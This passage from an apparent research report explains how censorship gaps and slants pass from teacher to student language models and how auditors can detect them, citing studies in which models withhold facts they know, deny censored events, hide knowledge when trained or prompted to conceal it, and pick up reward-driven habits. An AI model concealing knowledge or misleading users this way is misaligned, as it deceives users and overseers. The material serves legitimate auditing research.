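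Models that became more extreme usually became less coherent too. One optimistic model ended up answering almost entirely in lucky emojis, which any developer would notice.

Repeated DPO, by contrast, made traits grow across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Roe and colleagues continued training the same model in each round, treating its latest answers as preferred and the initial model's answers as rejected, to imitate users who always favour the newest version. The answers mostly remained coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. The growth mostly disappeared when the team restarted from the initial model in each round.

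The difference makes sense because training a fresh copy to imitate its predecessor doesn't reward it for showing the trait more strongly, and imperfect copying tends to lose some of the trait. Repeated DPO rewards each model for moving further from the initial model, and each round starts from the model the last round produced. These experiments used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, and none of the traits was a knowledge gap. Wang and colleagues did find that political bias grew through imitation, but in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

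### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a slant that grew in a commercial product. After GPT-5.1 launched, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175 percent more often. OpenAI traced much of the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers mentioning goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

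The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. The reward applied only when the model was using that personality, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it wasn't. OpenAI also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which reward makes the word more common, and answers written by models then add the word to later training data.

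OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction against goblins to its coding product, Codex. OpenAI hadn't intended this slant, and its account doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused answers. Once employees noticed the habit, they could easily search for it, which wouldn't be true of a subject the model had gradually stopped mentioning.

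### Losing a subject by chance

An omission can grow even if no judge or reward favours it. Suppose a subject appears in one in 10,000 of the texts a model generates, and a developer samples 10,000 of them to train the next model. The chance that none mentions the subject is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 percent. If that happens, and the next model starts from random weights and has no other training data, it will have no information about the subject, and neither will later models trained the same way.

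If the subject survives, it faces the same risk in the next generation. If each model reproduces the frequencies in its data exactly, the chance that the subject has disappeared is 73 percent after five generations and 84 percent after ten. Its average frequency over many chains stays at one in 10,000 because it becomes more common in the few chains where it survives.

Common sampling settings speed up the loss. Developers often set a temperature below 1, which makes a model choose probable tokens more often. If mentioning the subject depended on a single choice between two tokens, a temperature of 0.8 would cut the frequency of mentions from one in 10,000 texts to about one in 100,000. A sample of 10,000 texts would then have a 90 percent chance of containing no mentions.

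Guo and colleagues used this temperature to train Llama 2 and Mistral models over ten generations, with 50,000 generated passages in each. Rare language forms disappeared before common ones, as iterated learning predicts. The link between sentence structure and meaning stayed systematic when they kept the 70 percent of passages that best conveyed information, but not when they kept a random 70 percent. They studied grammar and vocabulary rather than topics, and a quality filter wouldn't necessarily preserve a rare topic.

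This matters for deliberate gaps because a censored teacher may already mention a subject so rarely that ordinary sampling removes it entirely. Including real data reduces the risk. If each sample includes 1,000 texts from the original source, a lost subject has a 9.5 percent chance of returning in each generation. The risk is also lower for a student that learned about the subject in pretraining.

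### When a slant shrinks

A strong KL penalty limits how much of a slant reaches the policy. With b = 2, the judge that preferred informative answers 40 percent of the time moves the policy only half as far as the judge's own preference. But the penalty also limits how much the policy learns of everything else the developer wants to teach it.

Mixing sources helps when they don't share the slant. If a developer averages that judge's rewards with those of two neutral judges, ideal training at b = 0.1 leaves 21 percent of answers informative instead of 1.7 percent. The slant is still larger than in any of the judges, so the developer still needs a stronger penalty. Equal and opposite slants in two judges would cancel out. Mixing can also work for imitation. Adding an honest teacher's answers about China removed most of the denials from Conmy's student.

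If a slant is linked to neither quality nor the judge's preferences, reward training should not enlarge it, but may not shrink it either. GX-Chen and colleagues propose giving extra reward to good answers that the starting policy rarely writes, so that ideal training makes all good answers equally likely. In their tests on language and chemistry models, this made outputs more varied without lowering their quality. The method could in principle bring back informative answers, provided that the policy still writes them occasionally and the judge scores them as good.

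## How can a developer tell whether a gap was passed on, and whether it grew?

A developer who suspects a particular gap can find out fairly reliably whether it passed to a student. The best method is to train a second student on the same prompts, but with answers from a source that lacks the gap, and compare how the two students treat the suspected subject. A gap that nobody suspects is much harder to find, because most tests need a list of questions and a judge that can identify what an answer leaves out.

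### Matched prompts

A student model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen protests might refuse to discuss any killing of protesters. An auditor can check this by pairing each sensitive prompt with one that differs only in its subject. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) wrote 32 prompts on subjects sensitive in China and gave each a Western counterpart. Frank paired questions about Tiananmen with questions about the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, and questions about Xinjiang with questions about the US internment of Japanese Americans.

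The prompts ranged from neutral to provocative because some models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4, refuse only the more hostile ones. Chinese models also refused neutral prompts. One of them, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 sensitive prompts in English, but in Chinese it refused some questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong.

A developer can measure a model's gap by pairing each sensitive prompt with a similar one that isn't sensitive. The gap is the share of sensitive prompts on which the model withholds or distorts the answer, minus the same share for the other prompts.

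An auditor can also compare models' answers across whole sets of questions. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2025), in *Relative Bias*, asked eight models and chatbots 100 questions about topics sensitive in China and 100 about topics sensitive in US politics. R1 on DeepSeek's website stood out from the others on the Chinese set but not on the American one. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon stood out on neither. An audit should therefore test the same version of the teacher, on the same service, that generated the training data.

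### The control student

An audit needs at least four models: the source of the gap, the student before training, the student after training, and a control student. The control starts from the same model as the student and trains on the same prompts, but the answers it trains on come from a source without the gap. Any change in the control is an effect of training in general.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) compares a student trained on watermarked text with a control student whose teacher had no watermark. The researchers put the watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, into a teacher's text and trained the first student on 40,000 passages of it. Their detector flagged 79 percent of that student's own texts, but only 1.4 percent of the control student's.

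Casademunt and colleagues found a similar contrast while trying to make censored Qwen models more honest. Training on a standard set of chat examples made the models more truthful about censored subjects, but training on the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek made them less honest. An auditor who saw only the second result could not have told whether the questions or the answers caused the drop in honesty.

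The ideal control source is the teacher without the gap, such as a checkpoint from before the developer added it. Another uncensored model can serve instead, but the two students may then differ for unrelated reasons, such as the length of the answers they copied. If the gap might come from a judge or reward model, the developer needs to replace that model in the control and keep everything else the same.

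Chance also affects each training run. Roe and colleagues found that changing only the random choices could remove amplification entirely, so it is worth training several copies of each student if the budget allows.

### Scoring the answers

A developer has to score official lines, false statements and omissions as well as refusals. Frank gave several Qwen models 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese. Qwen3-8B refused four of them, and two newer Qwen3.5 models refused none. But a judge also rated how closely the remaining answers followed the Communist Party's account, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 4.83 for the older model to 5.00 for the newer ones.

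AI judges may label answers evasive when people would not. Out of 96 answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 43 as evasive about China, and a human rater agreed on only 14 of those. The rater considered most of the other 29 partly factual, vague or accurate. The two agreed on 87.5 percent of answers when the categories were broader. Some leading models refused to grade such answers.

These errors do less harm to the transfer ratio than one might expect. Suppose a judge flags a share h of the answers that have the gap and a share f of those that don't. If the true share with the gap is t, the judge flags

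f + (h − f) · t

The measured difference between two models is then the true difference multiplied by (h − f). The transfer ratio divides one difference by another, so this factor cancels. With h = 0.9 and f = 0.3, a true difference of 50 points is measured as 30, but the ratio stays the same.

The cancellation works only if the judge's error rates are the same for every model and for both halves of each pair. Judges can favour answers from related models, so an auditor should use judges from several families, preferably unrelated to the teacher or the student. Arbabi and Kerschbaum kept their two judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, out of the set of models they compared. Human raters should also score a sample of each model's answers to check that the judges' error rates are similar.

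A judge that has the same gap is a more serious problem, because it may flag answers with the gap no more often than answers without it. In that case h equals f and every model looks the same. To check for this, the auditor can ask a specialist to write pairs of answers, one complete and one with the gap. If the judge can't distinguish the two, it is useless on that subject, even if it agrees closely with other judges.

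### How many prompts?

Small audits can give badly wrong results. Frank first screened models with eight prompts on Chinese subjects and eight on Western counterparts, then with 32 of each. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 censored the Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than the Western ones in the first screen, but only 9 points more often in the second. Baidu's ERNIE censored the Western subjects 50 points more often in the first screen, then the Chinese subjects 74 points more often in the second. Frank attributes these changes to noise in small samples. But they are too large to be due to chance alone if the two sets of prompts were alike, so the choice of prompts probably mattered too.

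Finding no withheld answers proves little when the sample is small. If a student withholds answers at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So an auditor who finds none in n prompts can rule out only rates above roughly 3/n, with 95 percent confidence.

With no cases in 100 prompts, that upper limit on the true rate is 3 percent. For the Qwen3.5 models, with no refusals in 16 prompts, it is about 17 percent. In the *R1dacted* study, the DeepSeek released student that censored the most did so on 0.3 percent of the questions. Ruling out a rate that low takes at least 1,000 prompts without a single case. Rewording one question 1,000 times does not give 1,000 independent prompts, because a student will tend to treat all the versions alike.

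Comparing groups of models requires many models as well as many prompts. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares four American and four Chinese models on 58 matched pairs of political and non-political requests. It estimates that a model's country of origin changed its treatment of political requests by 18.4 points. But there are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of those divisions produced a difference at least that large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the two most permissive American models, the estimate was −0.9 points.

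### A worked example

Suppose a company uses one censored model as both teacher and judge. It first trains a student on the model's answers, then uses the model's preferences as the reward in reinforcement learning. To audit the result, it writes 400 matched pairs of prompts. It also trains a control student in the same way, using an uncensored version of the same model as teacher and judge. Three judges from other families score every answer, the majority decides, and specialists check 100 answers from each model. These are invented results for the first stage:

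| Model | Withheld or distorted, sensitive prompts | Withheld or distorted, matched prompts | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 78% | 6% | 72 |
| Student before training | 10% | 4% | 6 |
| Control student after distillation | 14% | 6% | 8 |
| Student after distillation | 40% | 7% | 33 |

The transfer ratio is (33 − 6)/(72 − 6), or 0.41, when measured from the untrained student. Distillation also slightly increased the control's gap, so the control is a better baseline. Measured from the control, the ratio is (33 − 8)/(72 − 8), or 0.39.

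The company can estimate the ratio's uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws 400 pairs at random from its 400, allowing repeats, recalculates the ratio, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results give a 95 percent confidence interval, which here is about 0.29 to 0.49 if all the answers are independent.

The company then repeats the test during reinforcement learning:

| Stage | Student's gap | Control's gap | Transfer ratio | 95% interval |
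|---|---|---|---|---|
| After distillation | 33 | 8 | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.49 |
| Halfway through reinforcement learning | 52 | 9 | 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| End of reinforcement learning | 77 | 10 | 1.08 | 0.97 to 1.19 |

The first interval is well above 0, so the gap passed to the student through distillation. It then more than doubled during reinforcement learning. But the last interval includes 1, so the company can't yet conclude that training amplified the gap beyond the teacher's. The student's gap is only 5 points larger, and the company would need about 1,300 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

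The growth could come from the judge's preferences, or from reinforcement learning acting on habits that the student had already copied. A third student, trained with the censored teacher but the uncensored judge, would help settle this. If its gap stayed near 33 points, the judge's preferences would be responsible for the growth. The intervals also account only for variation in the choice of prompts, so a second training run could give different figures.

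The company should decide before the audit how large a difference it will ignore, because with enough prompts even a trivial one becomes statistically significant. Arbabi and Kerschbaum based this margin on how much their comparison models normally differ, setting it at 2.81 standard deviations of those models' average scores.

### Missing or withheld?

The simplest way to tell missing from withheld knowledge is to ask many times and see whether the facts ever come out.

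Casademunt and colleagues used 90 questions on subjects censored in China and a list of more than 1,500 facts that good answers could contain. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model revealed 26 percent of the facts at first, and 73 percent after further training that encouraged honesty on unrelated subjects. That training data didn't cover the censored subjects, so the model must already have had these facts.

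The test can't show that the other 27 percent were missing, since a different method might have brought out more of them. In three much larger Chinese models, including a version of R1, the best methods also made answers far more truthful, but no method removed every falsehood. The researchers favoured questions that a Qwen model sometimes answered truthfully, so the results may not apply to subjects on which a model is always silent.

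They then tested lie detection. A censored model, shown its own answers as if another model had written them, separated true from false almost as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini did. A model that can identify its own answer as false probably has the relevant knowledge. Asking a model directly whether it had said anything inaccurate was less reliable. The smaller of the two models reported errors more often after true answers than after false ones. Accuracy would probably be lower in practice, because the team left out ambiguous answers, which an auditor would have to deal with.

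Written reasoning can also reveal knowledge that a model withholds from its answers. For example, Qiu and colleagues found R1 mentioning information in its reasoning that it then left out of its answers. But a model can repeat a prompt's keywords without knowing anything about the event, so details that the prompt didn't mention are better evidence.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked inside six models for differences between refusals from ignorance and safety refusals. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts. Each set had a request the model couldn't answer (for instance, because it concerned a fictional person), a similar request it should refuse on safety or privacy grounds, and an answerable version of each. In all six models, the two kinds of refusal shared much of the same internal pattern, and the differences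 emerged mainly in the later layers. A classifier trained on safety refusals recognised refusals from ignorance with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, so detecting a refusal inside a model doesn't reveal the reason for it. It is also uncertain what pattern a student would show if it had learned to claim ignorance of a real event it knew about.

Classifiers trained on a model's internal values need controls of their own. Frank trained some that perfectly separated politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones, but others just as perfectly separated food from technology, and even reproduced randomly shuffled labels. With 48 prompts and thousands of internal values per prompt, a classifier can fit almost any division. The real classifiers beat those trained on shuffled labels only on prompts left out of training, where the latter fell to chance. A model can also recognise a sensitive subject without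 withholding it. The Chinese model Yi-1.5-9B recognised these subjects but never refused to discuss them in English.

The relearning test takes more work, but it can expose suppressed knowledge that no question brings out. The auditor should give the control student the same brief training to show how fast a model without the gap improves.

### Concealed knowledge on unknown subjects

All these tests require the auditor to know which subject to ask about. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tried to detect concealment without knowing the subject. They trained or prompted models to hide what they knew about one subject, such as athletes or wars. They then had the models write short stories on unrelated themes and used a classifier to predict from the stories whether a model was hiding something.

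The classifier was 98 percent accurate when training caused the concealment and 63 percent accurate when a prompt caused it, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ten computer science students tried the same task on one model and scored 70 percent on trained concealment and 64 percent on prompted concealment. For prompted concealment in models with 70 billion parameters or more, the classifier did no better than guessing, even when it had been trained on text from the model being tested.

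The classifier detected the trained models at every size tested, up to 32 billion parameters. Ashok and colleagues attribute this to damage from the training, which made the models' text more repetitive and less fluent. A student that learned to withhold information by training on a teacher's answers would seem closer to these models, but ordinary distillation wouldn't necessarily cause the same damage, so the 98 percent figure may not apply to inherited gaps.

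### Inspecting the training data

A developer who has the student's training data can search it for the sensitive subject and read the results. Reading a random sample is much less useful, because a few censored answers can pass on the gap and a sample can easily miss them. Ten censored answers among roughly 1,000 examples were enough to make Naseh and colleagues' student censor most questions about Taiwan. If an auditor reads 1,000 random examples from a set of 800,000 and finds no censored answers, the set could still contain about 2,400 of them by the 3/n rule.

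A search also fails when no single example mentions the subject, as in the Phantom Transfer data. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, found that such data can still reveal the topic of a slant when taken as a whole. They used an embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Writing v for the embedding, they calculated

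signature = average over all prompts of [ v(answer) − v(clean answer) ]

where the clean answer comes from a model without the slant. They then looked for the words whose embeddings were closest to this signature. For a dataset slanted towards Catholicism, the closest words included "spirituality" and "religion".

The method counted as successful if any of the 20 closest words was related to the slant. When the researchers knew which model had written the data, they could take clean answers from the same model. The best version of the method then identified 97 percent of the slants and wrongly pointed to another slant in 7 percent of the comparisons. Its correlation was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When they didn't know which model had written the data, they took clean answers from two other models. The method then identified 57 percent of the slants and wrongly pointed to another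 slant in 11 percent of the comparisons, with a correlation of 0.46.

The signature often shows only the general category of a slant. It sometimes failed to distinguish Ronald Reagan from Joseph Stalin, and it can't show whether the data favour or oppose their topic. Jürß and Liò tested only datasets in which every answer came from a model with a single slant, and they needed the original prompts.

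They didn't look for omissions, but the same subtraction might reveal some. If clean answers mention a subject that the teacher's answers avoid, the signature should point away from that subject, so an auditor could examine the words farthest from the signature as well as those closest to it. This would work only if the prompts led the clean model to mention the subject.

### Tracing the teacher

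An outside auditor may not know which model taught a student, and therefore which gaps to look for. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from five candidates. Measuring how similar the student's text was to each candidate's was almost no help. Using grammatical patterns, such as a preference for certain sequences of nouns and verbs, they identified the teacher in up to about 70 percent of cases, depending on the task, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

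Comparing a student with an earlier version of itself works much better. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measured how much better the student predicts each candidate teacher's text than an earlier checkpoint of the student does. The candidate whose text shows the largest improvement is the most likely teacher. This method identified the right teacher for all 19 students the researchers had trained, and for seven public models taught by R1, including the six students DeepSeek released. In one test, it could identify the teacher after the student had trained on only 32 examples.

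The method needs access to the student's probabilities, and it failed for all seven public models when the researchers used only R1's final answers without its reasoning. This is a serious limit because many companies hide their models' reasoning. Deciding whether any of the candidates taught the student is also harder. On the researchers' own students, accuracy was 83 percent when they had calibrated the method on other students of the same teacher, but 61 percent for a new teacher, where guessing would give 50 percent.

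Rawat and colleagues also found signs that Alibaba's QwQ-32B learned from R1, though they call such results preliminary. QwQ rarely refuses the questions that R1 censors, so if R1 did help to train it, QwQ is another student that inherited very few of its teacher's refusals.

Knowing the teacher gives an auditor a list of gaps to test for, but doesn't show that any of them passed to the student. A teacher's influence can be confined to the subjects in the training data. In an experiment in *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), 50 of a student's 1,000 training examples were answers to mathematics problems from a teacher with a detectable fingerprint. The fingerprint appeared in 57 of the student's answers to 100 new mathematics problems and in none of its answers to 100 general instructions.

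### Gaps that nobody thought to look for

Some methods search for gaps without a list of subjects. Rager and colleagues tested their automated search for refused topics on Tulu 3, a model whose developers had published its safety training data. The search found about 30 of the 36 topics the model had learned to refuse. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics worked almost as well, but asking directly revealed none of the Chinese political topics that DeepSeek's largest student refused. Neither method would find a subject that a model discusses freely but inaccurately.

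Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the internal activity of pairs of models, using a tool that picks out features found in only one of them. Without specifying what to look for, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model. They also found the Party feature in a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. This doesn't show that R1 passed the feature on, because Qwen3-8B could have had it before that training. Missing knowledge would presumably leave no feature in a student model, so an auditor would have to look for features that only the comparison model has.

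For reward models, exhaustive token search avoids the need for a list of subjects, but it covers only one-word answers.

An audit can miss an omission that all of its models share. Casademunt and colleagues drew their list of facts from 20 answers per question by GPT-4.1 mini, keeping a fact only if it appeared in at least three of the answers and Gemini 3 Flash confirmed it. This is a sensible way to exclude errors, and American models are a reasonable source on subjects that China censors. But if GPT-4.1 mini rarely mentioned an event, the event would not be on the list, and a student model's score would not fall for omitting it. Human specialists and sources outside the AI industry can add facts that the models omit, but only on subjects that someone has thought to include.
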